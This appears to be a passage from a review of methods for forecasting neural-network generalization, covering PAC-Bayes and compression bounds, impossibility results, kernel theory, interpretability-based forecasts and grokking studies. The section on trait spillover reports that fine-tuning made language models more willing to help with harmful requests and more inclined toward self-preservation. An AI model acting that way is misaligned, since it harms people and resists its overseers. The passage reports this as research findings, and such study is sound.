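The complexity term is small for candidate networks h that had a large weight P(h) from the start. One natural choice of weights favors networks with short descriptions. With these weights, if a file of C bits can store the network, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about 0.69C + 2 ln C.

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits, and the complexity term is about 14.9, or 1,490 percentage points. If the network could be compressed to 10,000 bits, the term would be 0.26, which would guarantee a test error of at most 26% if the network made no training errors.

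### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single network with a probability distribution over networks. The prior P is a distribution over weights chosen before training, and Q is another chosen afterwards, usually centered on the trained weights. The bound concerns a randomized network that draws new weights from Q each time it classifies a picture. With m training examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

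kl(training error, test error) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The function kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) on the left measures how far apart the two error rates are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) on the right measures how much Q differs from P.

A flat solution tolerates imprecise weights, which makes this divergence smaller and lowers the bound on test error. For example, suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and training moves the weight by 1. If Q also has standard deviation 1, the divergence is 0.5. If the network works only when the weight is accurate to about 0.1, Q needs a standard deviation of 0.1 and the divergence rises to 2.3.

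Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. They centered the prior on the random starting weights, then adjusted Q by gradient descent to minimize the bound.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, original | Test error, randomized | KL(Q‖P) | Bound |
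|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

For the first network, δ was 0.025, and the right-hand side is (5,144 + 14.6)/54,999, or about 0.094. The randomized network's training error was 2.8%, and the largest test error within a kl distance of 0.094 from 2.8% is about 16%.

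A bound of 16% for a network with more than eight times as many weights as training examples was a considerable advance. The bound also distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, which the number of weights cannot do. But it is nearly five times the randomized network's actual error, and it does not apply to the original network. The bounds also do not rank the networks correctly by test error. Of the six architectures trained on true labels, the one with the lowest test error has the second-highest bound, although their errors differ by only half a percentage point.

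### Bounds that rise while test error falls

A loose bound could still be informative if it rose and fell with test error, but some bounds do the opposite. In the 40-measure study, the spectral bound tended to be higher for networks that generalized better. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that several bounds also increase as the training set grows, even though test error falls.

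In one experiment, five-layer networks were trained on different numbers of handwritten digits, with the weights updated after every example. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, while the theoretical bounds on test error grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds rose by a factor of 4.8. The bounds rose despite being divided by √m because, with more data, the weights moved further from their starting values and the product of the layers' stretching factors grew roughly in proportion to m. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

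Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind most bounds of this kind. It requires training error and test error to be close for every network in some set at once. They proved that it can fail even when the set is limited to the networks that training produces.

The simplest example is a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A few inputs indicate the class, and many more are random noise. One step of training sets the weights to the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its class (1 or −1). An example's score is the classifier's total multiplied by the example's class, so a positive score means a correct answer. With the scales used in the example, the informative inputs add 4 to every score. The noise inputs add about 32 for a training example, because the weights contain a copy of that example's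 own noise. For a new example they add roughly zero, give or take 1 if there are a thousand times as many noise inputs as training examples. Scores are therefore about 36 on training examples and 4 on new ones, and almost every answer is correct.

Reversing the sign of the noise in each training example changes its score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of the altered examples wrong. The altered set is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a few unlucky training sets, but they must be the same ones for every classifier. The remaining sets therefore still include one where a classifier that is nearly perfect on new data gets every example wrong, so the guarantee can't be much better than 100%.

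Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units trained to tell two concentric spheres apart. Its test error fell as the training set grew, but it misclassified the training points when they were moved to the other sphere. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations near the training examples. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also considered a simpler cause, that margins are distorted only around the training data, but found no strong evidence for it.

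The result applies only to two-sided bounds, which also rule out a test error far below the training error. It does not cover training with an explicit penalty such as weight decay. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that later theorists recovered uniform convergence by analyzing a substitute for the trained network or a restricted problem. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that bounds based on randomizing or compressing a network may succeed for a similar reason, because these changes smooth out the fluctuations. If so, those bounds explain the accuracy of the modified network but leave out part of the original.

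### Why some bounds cannot be tight

Gastpar and colleagues asked whether a better formula could remove the looseness altogether. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training procedure and every source of data. Their first main theorem rules this out under two conditions:

- The formula uses only the training set, the trained network and the class of networks it came from. It has no information about how training chose the network.
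- The networks are flexible enough to label some set of d examples in every possible way, and the training set has at most d/2 examples.

Any such formula must then be off by about 12.5 percentage points or more in a large share of cases. For example, suppose we label 10,000 pictures by coin flip and train on 5,000 of them. One training procedure happens to return a network that labels all 10,000 correctly, so its error is zero. Another returns a network that fits the 5,000 training pictures but is right on only half of the rest, so its error over all 10,000 is 25%. In both cases, the formula's inputs are a training set and a network that fits it perfectly, so the formula cannot distinguish the two cases. The best compromise is an estimate of 12.5%, which is off by 12.5 points in both.

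Giving the formula a full description of the training procedure helps only partly. A second theorem shows that if a procedure learns one group of problems well, there must be other problems on which no formula can reliably estimate its error, because a small training set from the first group can look just like one from the others. In an example with 11 classes, the learner is either always right or wrong 91% of the time. No formula can estimate its error to within 45 percentage points with a probability above about 60%, and choosing between the two possible values at random would succeed half the time.

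Neither theorem shows that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds meet the conditions, and that uniform tightness may not matter to someone who can check a bound against measured error. Real labels are also far from random. Gastpar and colleagues therefore advise theorists to state which kinds of data a bound is for, or which assumptions about training it needs. A regression fitted to a population of models also avoids the impossibility result by relying on an assumption, namely that new networks and data resemble the old ones, but researchers usually leave this assumption unstated.

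### A soft preference for simple solutions

Wilson argues that the required assumption has been available for decades. He disputes the conclusion, drawn from the random-label experiment, that deep learning requires a new understanding of generalization. In his view, which functions a network is biased toward matters more than how many it could represent.

Wilson uses a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + ... up to a very high power, to illustrate a soft inductive bias, which discourages complicated solutions without forbidding them. Training minimizes the errors on the data plus a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for each coefficient, with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on x and 1,024 when it is on x¹⁰. The trained polynomial is a line when the data lie on one, even though countless other curves fit equally well, but it uses the high powers to fit data that are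 pure noise.

The bound based on file size expresses the same idea. It doesn't limit what a network could have learned, but it is smaller for a network that fits its training data and compresses well. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% that Lotfi and colleagues computed in 2022 for the test error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters, and similar non-vacuous bounds for language models. Some of these bounds become tighter as networks grow, because larger trained networks can often be compressed into smaller files.

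This is compatible with the impossibility theorems. The file-size bound is always valid, but it is tight only when a compressible network fits the data, which rules out random labels. The reply therefore explains convincingly how a flexible network can generalize at all, but less completely why real networks do. The bound relies on measuring compressibility, not explaining it, and Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards it. He suspects simple solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so almost any search finds them. In support, he cites experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew weights at random until the loss was low and got networks that generalized competitively with normally trained ones.

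A bound of 16.6% is also too coarse for comparing good networks. The CIFAR-10 ResNets in the 2018 margin study had test errors between 6.5% and 17%, so such a bound would barely separate the worst from the best.

### When stability is a sufficient explanation

Other theorems use algorithmic stability instead of sets of networks. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example would hardly change the trained network. The network then can't depend much on any single example, so its error on training examples should be close to its error on new ones.

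Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, follows the difference between two training runs whose data differ in one example. At each step, training multiplies the existing difference by at most a factor a and adds at most a new difference b. The accumulated limit, or certificate, follows the rule

new certificate = a × old certificate + b

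When b = 0.01, the certificate never exceeds 0.1 if a = 0.9, but it reaches about 1,378 after 100 steps if a = 1.1. The expected generalization gap is at most the final certificate times a constant that depends on the loss, so a small certificate is enough to explain a small gap.

A second theorem describes cases where no such explanation is possible. In some linear regressions with more coefficients than examples, the fitted model passes through every noisy training point and still predicts well. Replacing one example can change the model considerably, but mostly in directions in which new data vary little, so the certificate is large even though the test error is small.

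Katende's experiments are too limited to show which case applies to deep networks. They use linear regression on artificial data, and the certificate can change greatly when the test error barely does. Raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.4 increased the certificate eightfold, from 0.0056 to 0.0448, while the test error rose only from 0.06044 to 0.06045.

### Calculating the error of very wide networks

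*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula for test error. It relies on an earlier result that training an infinitely wide network with squared error as the loss is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training input. The network's architecture determines the similarity function, called the kernel.

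Every kernel has a list of basic patterns, its eigenfunctions, which can be combined to make any target function. For inputs on a circle, these are waves of different frequencies. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ that reflects how strongly the kernel favors it. The theory assigns each pattern a learnability,

learnability = λ / (λ + κ)

On average, a trained network reproduces 80% of a pattern with learnability 0.8. The constant κ is the same for all patterns. When training fits the data exactly, κ takes the value that makes the learnabilities add up to the number of training examples.

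Suppose a kernel has six patterns with eigenvalues 4, 4, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and there are three training examples. Trying κ = 1 gives learnabilities of 4/5 = 0.8, 1/2 = 0.5 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, each occurring twice. Their sum is 1.6 + 1 + 0.4 = 3, so κ = 1 is correct. If the target consists of one pattern with learnability L and the labels contain no noise, the predicted test error is

test error = (1 − L)² × n / (n − sum of all squared learnabilities)

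Here the squares add up to 1.86, so the last factor is 3/1.14, or 2.63. The table also shows the results with a fourth example, for which κ is about 0.41. A network that always answered zero would have an error of 1.

| Eigenvalue of the target pattern | Learnability, 3 examples | Test error, 3 examples | Learnability, 4 examples | Test error, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
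| 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.38 | 1.46 |

The fourth training example adds exactly 1 to the total learnability, and the half-learned patterns gain the most. On the patterns that the network learns least easily, training produces a higher error than always predicting zero, because the network fits them as patterns it learns more easily.

According to this theory, a network generalizes well because the target matches the patterns its architecture favors. Total learnability is fixed, so making one pattern easier to learn must make others harder. Simon and colleagues proved that the total is exactly fixed for kernel regression, but the formula for test error is an approximation that assumes the patterns behave like independent random quantities.

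They compared its predictions with networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units, trained on artificial problems and on pairs of classes from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The predictions matched the results well throughout, and in one experiment they did so down to a width of 20. The predictions used no coefficients fitted to the test results of other networks.

The theory can also identify tasks that a network will fail to learn. One is the parity problem, where the network must decide whether a string of d bits has an odd or even number of 1s. When d is odd, any kernel that treats all directions alike, including those of wide fully connected networks, has an error of at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))² after training on n examples. With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, the error is at least 0.82, barely better than always answering zero.

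### Where the calculation stops applying

Simon (2021) notes in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* that the theory covers only squared error, whereas most classifiers train on cross-entropy, and that the patterns and eigenvalues are known exactly only in the simplest cases. So for the image tasks, Simon and colleagues estimated them numerically from a large sample of data.

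The formula also requires knowing how much of each pattern the target contains, which takes either the correct answers in advance or an estimate from many labelled examples. Using it in place of a test set would therefore save little, but it is valuable for explaining the result.

The most important limit of kernel theories is that a kernel is fixed before training, while ordinary networks change their internal representations to suit the task. Wilson regards this ability to learn representations as largely what distinguishes neural networks from other models. For example, a network that predicts the angle of a face can learn to represent faces at similar angles alike, even when their pixels differ greatly. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that similar equations work for kernels taken from ResNets on CIFAR-100, but that evidence is about regression with those kernels, not the ResNets themselves.

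In *Representation Gap*, Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues (2026) derived how fast error shrinks with more training data in diffusion models, which generate new examples, such as points on a 3D shape, by gradually removing random noise. They measured error as the average squared distance from a real data point to the nearest output the model can produce. They proved that when the number of training examples, n, is large, this error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d), where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Ten times as much data divides the error by 10 if d is 2, but reduces it by only about 21% if d is 20.

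An architecture with a built-in symmetry can lower d. If a surface looks the same after any rotation around an axis, a model with that symmetry built in needs to learn one dimension instead of two, and ten times as much data then reduces the distance by a factor of 100. The theory therefore gives a reason to build known symmetries into an architecture. However, the proof assumes that the model generates exactly its training examples and their symmetric copies, and the result is again linked to ordinary test error through bounds.

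*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) presents five lines of evidence that a general theory is emerging. It lists ten open directions, including predicting how performance changes with scale and eliminating the need to tune training settings.

### A learned predictor with a probabilistic guarantee

Neural Complexity combines a trained predictor with a theorem. In *Neural Complexity Measures* (2020), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained a second network to predict a network's generalization gap, measured in loss. The predictor receives the network's outputs on training and held-out inputs, along with the training labels but not the held-out labels. When training networks with this predictor, they added the predicted gap to the loss as a penalty. They saved snapshots of these networks with their true gaps and used them to improve the predictor.

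The guarantee comes from testing the predictor on n randomly drawn networks and counting how often the true gap exceeds the forecast by more than a tolerance ε. The probability that this happens for another network from the same source is at most the observed share plus an allowance for sampling error. If 3% of 10,000 networks exceed the tolerance and the allowance is 2.7 percentage points, a new network's gap will be at most the forecast plus ε with a probability of at least 94.3%.

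This result works much like a test set made of networks instead of pictures. It would hold for any predictor, whatever its forecasts are based on, so it does not explain why a network generalizes. It also requires networks drawn independently from a fixed source. Snapshots from one training run are not independent, and using the forecast as a penalty changes the source, because training then produces different networks.

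On small problems, fitting sine curves to ten points, the forecasts had an R² of 0.959. They remained accurate when Lee and colleagues changed the learning rate or activation function, but became less accurate for much larger networks. On five image datasets, the penalty also gave higher test accuracy than both ordinary training and the best of three standard regularization methods.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best standard method | Neural Complexity |
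|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.31% | 98.57% | 99.03% |
| Fashion items | 88.21% | 89.50% | 89.74% |
| Japanese characters | 91.12% | 91.40% | 96.30% |
| House numbers | 93.23% | 94.88% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.76% | 80.92% | 81.15% |

Lee and colleagues argue that this feedback can reveal causes of generalization, because the predictor keeps learning whether reducing its forecast also reduced the actual gap. The experiment is an intervention, which makes it stronger evidence than a correlation across trained networks. It shows that the penalty as a whole is useful, most clearly on the Japanese characters. But the penalty is the output of a neural network, and they did not identify which property of the classifiers it changed.

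## Forecasts based on internal mechanisms and on theories of training

Interpretability researchers, unlike the designers of Neural Complexity, start by trying to work out how a trained network computes its answers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that fully understanding a network may make its behavior on unfamiliar data predictable, but calls detecting generalization failures a significant challenge for current methods.

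Most tests of this idea try to predict how a network behaves on kinds of input it never trained on. This is harder than predicting ordinary test error, because two networks with the same test error can do opposite things on unfamiliar inputs.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "((()". The unseen test strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the counting rule.

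All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On the unfamiliar strings, one group accepted nearly all, as the counting rule requires, and another rejected most, as the nesting rule requires. A third group, with 18 networks, accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket, but did not use this shortcut on familiar strings.

To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads, the components that set how much the network draws on each position of the input. They measured this attention from the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. In "())(", counting from the left, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones only at the third position, so that position violates the nesting rule. A head tracks violations if a single cut-off separates its attention to such positions from its attention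 to all the others, whether the violations get more attention or less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, and forecast that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as forecast. However, the method missed 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings.

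Li and colleagues also compared the head rule with two other forecasts. One used only the training settings (depth, width and weight decay). The other used a model fitted to general statistics of attention unrelated to nesting, such as the largest weight. Each score below is the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing scores 0.5.

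| Forecast based on | Random held-out networks | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the held-out networks shared their settings with networks used for fitting, the settings alone gave the best forecast, partly because single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. In the Small CNN Zoo, the settings alone also gave nearly the best forecast.

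The design almost guarantees that baseline's sharp drop in the right-hand column. Each held-out group consists of 30 networks with the same depth and weight decay, so only width varies within the group, and width had no significant effect on the rule. Hierarchical heads still scored 0.73 there. Looking inside a network can therefore help distinguish networks that differ in little more than their random seed, which no list of settings can do.

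The second experiment involved 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules differ on sentences like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Li and colleagues forecast that a network would follow the main-clause rule if an early head attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary.

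They report that 76% of the networks with such a head followed that rule, and that 85% of the networks that followed it had the head. Since 59 networks had the head, about 53 of the 79 must have followed the rule. Forecasting the main-clause rule for every network would then be right 67% of the time, and forecasting it only for networks with the head would be right about 72% of the time. This small gain is much weaker evidence than the bracket experiment provides.

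### Removing the attention patterns

A pattern that forecasts a rule may be part of how the network carries out that rule, or it may be only a by-product. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation (disabling part of a network and observing the effect). They made every head in a bracket network spread its attention evenly, so that no head could track violations.

The effect of removing the attention patterns depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend more to violations, and removing their patterns made networks follow the nesting rule less closely. Other heads, called sign-matching heads, attend to violations only if the string's final position is itself a violation. Networks with these heads followed the rule more closely after the ablation, so the pattern seemed to work against the rule within those networks, even though it was associated with following the rule across networks.

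This result concerns heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behavior on the unfamiliar strings. Their forecasts used heads classified on familiar strings, and ablating those heads tended to reduce nesting behavior whichever type of head a network had. The difference may arise because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to marking violations on unfamiliar strings. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and suppress it, but not that the pattern used for forecasting generally suppressed the rule.

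The question-forming networks are a clearer example of a forecast based on something that doesn't seem to cause the outcome. Ablating the relevant heads changed the networks' use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. But other parts of a network may take over when a head is ablated, and Li and colleagues treat a null result from ablation as weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. In the bracket networks, the effects of ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24, so a causal test on familiar data may not reveal what matters on unfamiliar data.

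Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which internal features that affected a language model's answers predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features that had no effect on the answers.

### Forecasts computed from the task

In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) derived forecasts from each task before training any network. The tasks are tables of about a hundred cells, such as sums of two digits in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A computer can list every input and work out what the training cells imply about the rest. The networks show grokking, in which accuracy on new examples rises long after the network has fitted its training data.

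The forecasts came from *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026), which studied transformers with about 12,000 weights. The later work repeated the experiments on transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights. Ootani preregistered the predictions and the criteria for success by fixing them before collecting the new data.

The first quantity is a ceiling on accuracy. If training leaves out every sum whose first number is 3, the remaining cells may not determine those answers. Given a class of rules that the table might follow, one can list those that fit the training cells and compute the best expected accuracy on the test cells. If 10 of the 30 test cells are undetermined, a perfect learner gets the other 20 right and guesses the rest. Ootani's figure of 71% is consistent with a one-in-seven chance of guessing each correctly, since (20 + 10/7)/30 is about 0.71.

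None of 144 networks significantly exceeded its ceiling. This is not very surprising, because a network could do so only through luck or a bias that the chosen class of rules doesn't include. Ootani also found that fewer networks grokked when the ceiling was lower. But a network counted as having grokked only if it reached 70% accuracy, which was nearly impossible under two of the four ceilings (100%, 71%, 43% and 14%). In the earlier study, the networks' final accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the ceiling, which is better evidence that the ceiling is informative.

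The second quantity, the distance D, measures how much the meaning of a symbol depends on its position. A symbol may stand for 2 when it is the first number and 5 when it is the second. D is the smallest number of swaps that would make the two codes agree. If the meanings of three symbols are rotated, two swaps restore them, so D = 2. Ootani predicted that networks would grok later when D was larger. Each fraction in the table shows how many networks grokked within 15,000 passes through the data.

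| Weights | Median passes to grok, D = 0 | Grokked, D = 4 | Grokked, D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 700 | 7/12 | 6/12 |
| 1 million | 900 | 2/12 | 0/12 |
| 50 million | 2,300 | 0/12 | 0/12 |

The rank correlation between D and the time to grok was 0.75, 0.85 and 0.84 at the three sizes. At the largest size, 0.84 is exactly what results when every network with D = 0 groks and no other network does. The experiment therefore shows that a conflict between the codes still prevents grokking in large networks, but not that a larger conflict is worse than a smaller one. Lower learning rates and three times as much training hardly helped the largest networks, so poor training settings are an unlikely explanation for the failures to grok.

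The third relationship, which concerned training rather than the task, was that a medium amount of weight decay had worked best in the earlier study. Ootani did not find this pattern when training networks from scratch, even at the original size, although very weak weight decay did become less effective as networks grew.

The two relationships that held up come from the task, as does the test error calculated for very wide networks. They apply to networks about 4,000 times larger than the originals, but only on the same tiny tables. Nobody can list all possible inputs for language or photographs, so the ceiling would have to be estimated, and Ootani leaves open whether an estimate would predict as well as the exact value.

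Ootani also promised a stronger test, in which a single formula would forecast the ceiling, the probability of grokking and its approximate time for five kinds of task not used to construct the formula. Ootani was to publish the predictions in advance, in a form that nobody could alter later, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Theories of what transformers can learn

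Other theories describe the transformer itself and derive which tasks it can solve. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) translated seven of these theories into forecasts of "easy" or "hard" for 19 tasks. They then trained small transformers on each task and checked whether they still solved it as the inputs grew longer. They also tested language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

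Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 forecasts of "hard" were right for the small transformers, but only 47 of 83 forecasts of "easy" were. According to Altabaa and colleagues, forecasts of "easy" were less accurate because theorists usually show that a task is easy by constructing weights that solve it, and training may never find those weights.

Most of the tasks were hard, so a useful theory must do better than always predicting "hard". Altabaa and colleagues do not make this comparison, but the figures in the last row of the table follow from their results. The best theory, C-RASP, treats a transformer as a program that counts how many earlier positions meet a condition. TC⁰ compares transformers to a broad class of fixed-depth circuits.

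| Forecast | Correct for small transformers | Correct for language models |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 12 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | 10 of 19 | 4 of 17 |
| Always "hard" | 11 of 19 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP clearly helps predict generalization in small transformers trained for a single task. For language models, none of the seven theories did as well as the constant forecast. Language models also failed at some tasks that the small transformers learned, so their training and data must matter in addition to the architecture.

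A correct forecast can also rest on the wrong explanation. Under several theories, parity, the odd-or-even problem that very wide networks also fail at, is hard because some simplified form of transformer cannot represent the answer. The small transformers did fail at parity, but they could not even fit a large training set of eight-bit strings, on which their accuracy stayed between 50% and 59%. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that training could not find a solution, which is a different problem from a solution not existing.

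Some wrong forecasts were more informative. C-RASP programs cannot look up a position by its content, so the theory classifies finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returning the symbol that followed it as a hard task. Small transformers learned the task, and some solved it on inputs eight times longer than any in training. The forecast was wrong because the theory leaves out this kind of lookup, which attention can perform.

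A theory does better when it only has to describe the best possible answer. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from sources that shared a hidden structure. For each of four tests, the researchers worked out what an ideal Bayesian predictor that knows this structure would do before they measured the transformers. All four predictions held. The ideal predictor has the lowest possible expected loss, and training lowers that same loss, so the theory only had to assume that training had worked well. It explains why the transformers make their predictions but doesn't explain much about how they compute them.

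### How traits spread after fine-tuning

Training a language model to show one trait can change its other traits. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured this for 24 traits, including agreeableness, power-seeking and a tendency to claim sentience. They fine-tuned three language models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, then had another model score the answers from 0 to 100 on every trait.

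The quantity to forecast is spillover, the change in trait B after fine-tuning for trait A:

spillover(A → B) = score of B after fine-tuning for A − score of B before

The scores are transformed to stretch differences near 0 and 100, then divided by their standard deviation. For example, a rise from 50 to 75 becomes about 1.1 after the transformation, so if the standard deviation is 2.2, the spillover is 0.5. Hunter and colleagues judged each forecast by its rank correlation with the measured spillover across all pairs of different traits.

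| Forecast based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show trait A | 0.58 |
| Average change in B after fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for trait A on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best conditions | 0.34–0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| The model's prediction of its own changes | about 0.24 |
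| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

If both quantities followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that the forecast put about 62% of pairs in the right order, and 0.71 would mean about 76%. The best forecast requires someone to have run the same experiment on another model, so it saves little work and explains nothing. Claude's forecasts needed no experiments, but instructing a model to show a trait also requires no training and worked much better.

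The third row of the table suggests that much of the spillover has little to do with the target trait. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the average change after fine-tuning correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the model and its earlier version, before the company trained it to be an assistant. Fine-tuning may therefore undo some of that training, whatever the new examples contain. This possible explanation came from the measurements, and it could be tested on other models by forecasting their changes from the earlier version alone.

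Fine-tuning for some harmless traits also strengthened unwelcome ones. Fine-tuning for cooperation made the models comply more with harmful requests (0.84 on the transformed scale), and fine-tuning them to claim sentience increased self-preservation (1.10). The experiments used one random seed for each run. The examples for one trait also often contained hints of others, which may explain part of the spillover.

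### Forecasts with and without a theory

Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 descriptions of the traits, the test questions and the scoring instructions, but no results. In eight conditions, they also gave it a theory to apply. One theory was that fine-tuning shifts a model between personas learned in earlier training, another was that traits correspond to directions in the model's internal representations, and a third was that traits spread according to how they correlate in human personality. In two other conditions, Claude could use any method or just its intuition.

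The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. The best theory-guided forecast and the two open-ended ones scored between 0.34 and 0.35, with overlapping confidence intervals. Repeating one open-ended condition with identical instructions gave scores from 0.29 to 0.35, so small differences between conditions mean little.

This is poor evidence that the theories are false. Claude had probably read about most of them, so its open-ended forecasts may have drawn on the same ideas. Some of the theories also predict little about particular traits. The most successful one, which attributes spillover to similarity between the model that wrote the examples and the model that learns from them, predicts broad changes but not which traits will change most.

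The human-personality theory made predictions specific enough that their failure was informative. Its forecast had an overall correlation of 0.32 with the results, but it was wrong about two effects of training for cooperation. It predicted that this training would make models more agreeable and less willing to help with harmful requests, but they became less agreeable and more willing to help with those requests.

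An explanation improves prediction only if a forecast that uses it beats a forecast made from the same information without it. The bracket experiment comes closest to this comparison. The hierarchical heads scored 0.73 on new settings and the general attention statistics scored 0.75, so understanding what the heads tracked did not improve accuracy. It did make fitting unnecessary. Li and colleagues had to fit the statistics to networks whose behavior they had already measured before the statistics were useful, but anyone who understands the nesting rule can say in advance what a head that tracks violations should indicate.

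Ootani's design doesn't show how well a forecast without the theory would have done. It does test whether a relationship survives a change of scale, which a regression on one population of networks cannot establish. Altabaa and colleagues don't report a baseline without the theory either, but one can be calculated from their results. C-RASP does better than a constant forecast of "hard" for small transformers but worse for language models.

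### Finding the same mechanism in other networks

A forecast based on a mechanism can transfer to another network only if researchers can recognize the mechanism there. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined attention heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment. It used language models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random seeds for each size.

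Such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every run, but their position in the network varied much more. A forecasting rule should therefore identify a head by what it does, as Li and colleagues did, instead of by its layer and number. The attention pattern also appeared earlier and became stronger in larger models, so a cut-off chosen on small networks may need adjusting.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announced a contest that applies the question to much larger models. Entrants receive a mathematical olympiad problem that a language model has solved, and must forecast whether the model will still be right after a change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. The organizers plan to test entries on 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models.

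The organizers have tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion weights. A classifier that reads the model's internal representations was right 58% of the time, and one that uses signs of the model's confidence as it reasons was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both accuracies varied by 7 to 10 points between splits of the data. Neither method requires knowing how the model solved the problem. No results from entrants seem to be available yet.

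## Whether predictive accuracy comes at the cost of explanation

Like the two trial methods for the mathematics contest, many predictors of test error work without any account of the mechanism. Their accuracy invites a worry that we can set out as an argument:

1. A fitted predictor uses any regularity in its model population that helps it predict.
2. High accuracy on held-out networks from the same population does not separate the causes of good generalization from things that merely accompany it.
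3. To design a better network, a developer needs to know what will happen when some part of training changes.
4. Accuracy alone therefore supports neither an explanation of generalization nor advice about design.

This argument does not establish whether accuracy makes explanation harder. That is a stronger claim and needs separate evidence.

### How well the premises hold up

There is strong evidence that fitted predictors use whatever regularities they find. In the Small CNN Zoo, the training settings alone predicted accuracy nearly as well as the weights did, and the search for a readable rule found little beyond a sign of failed training. Complexity measures are less prone to this problem, but researchers who choose a formula after seeing public scores are also doing a kind of fitting, as the 2020 contest showed.

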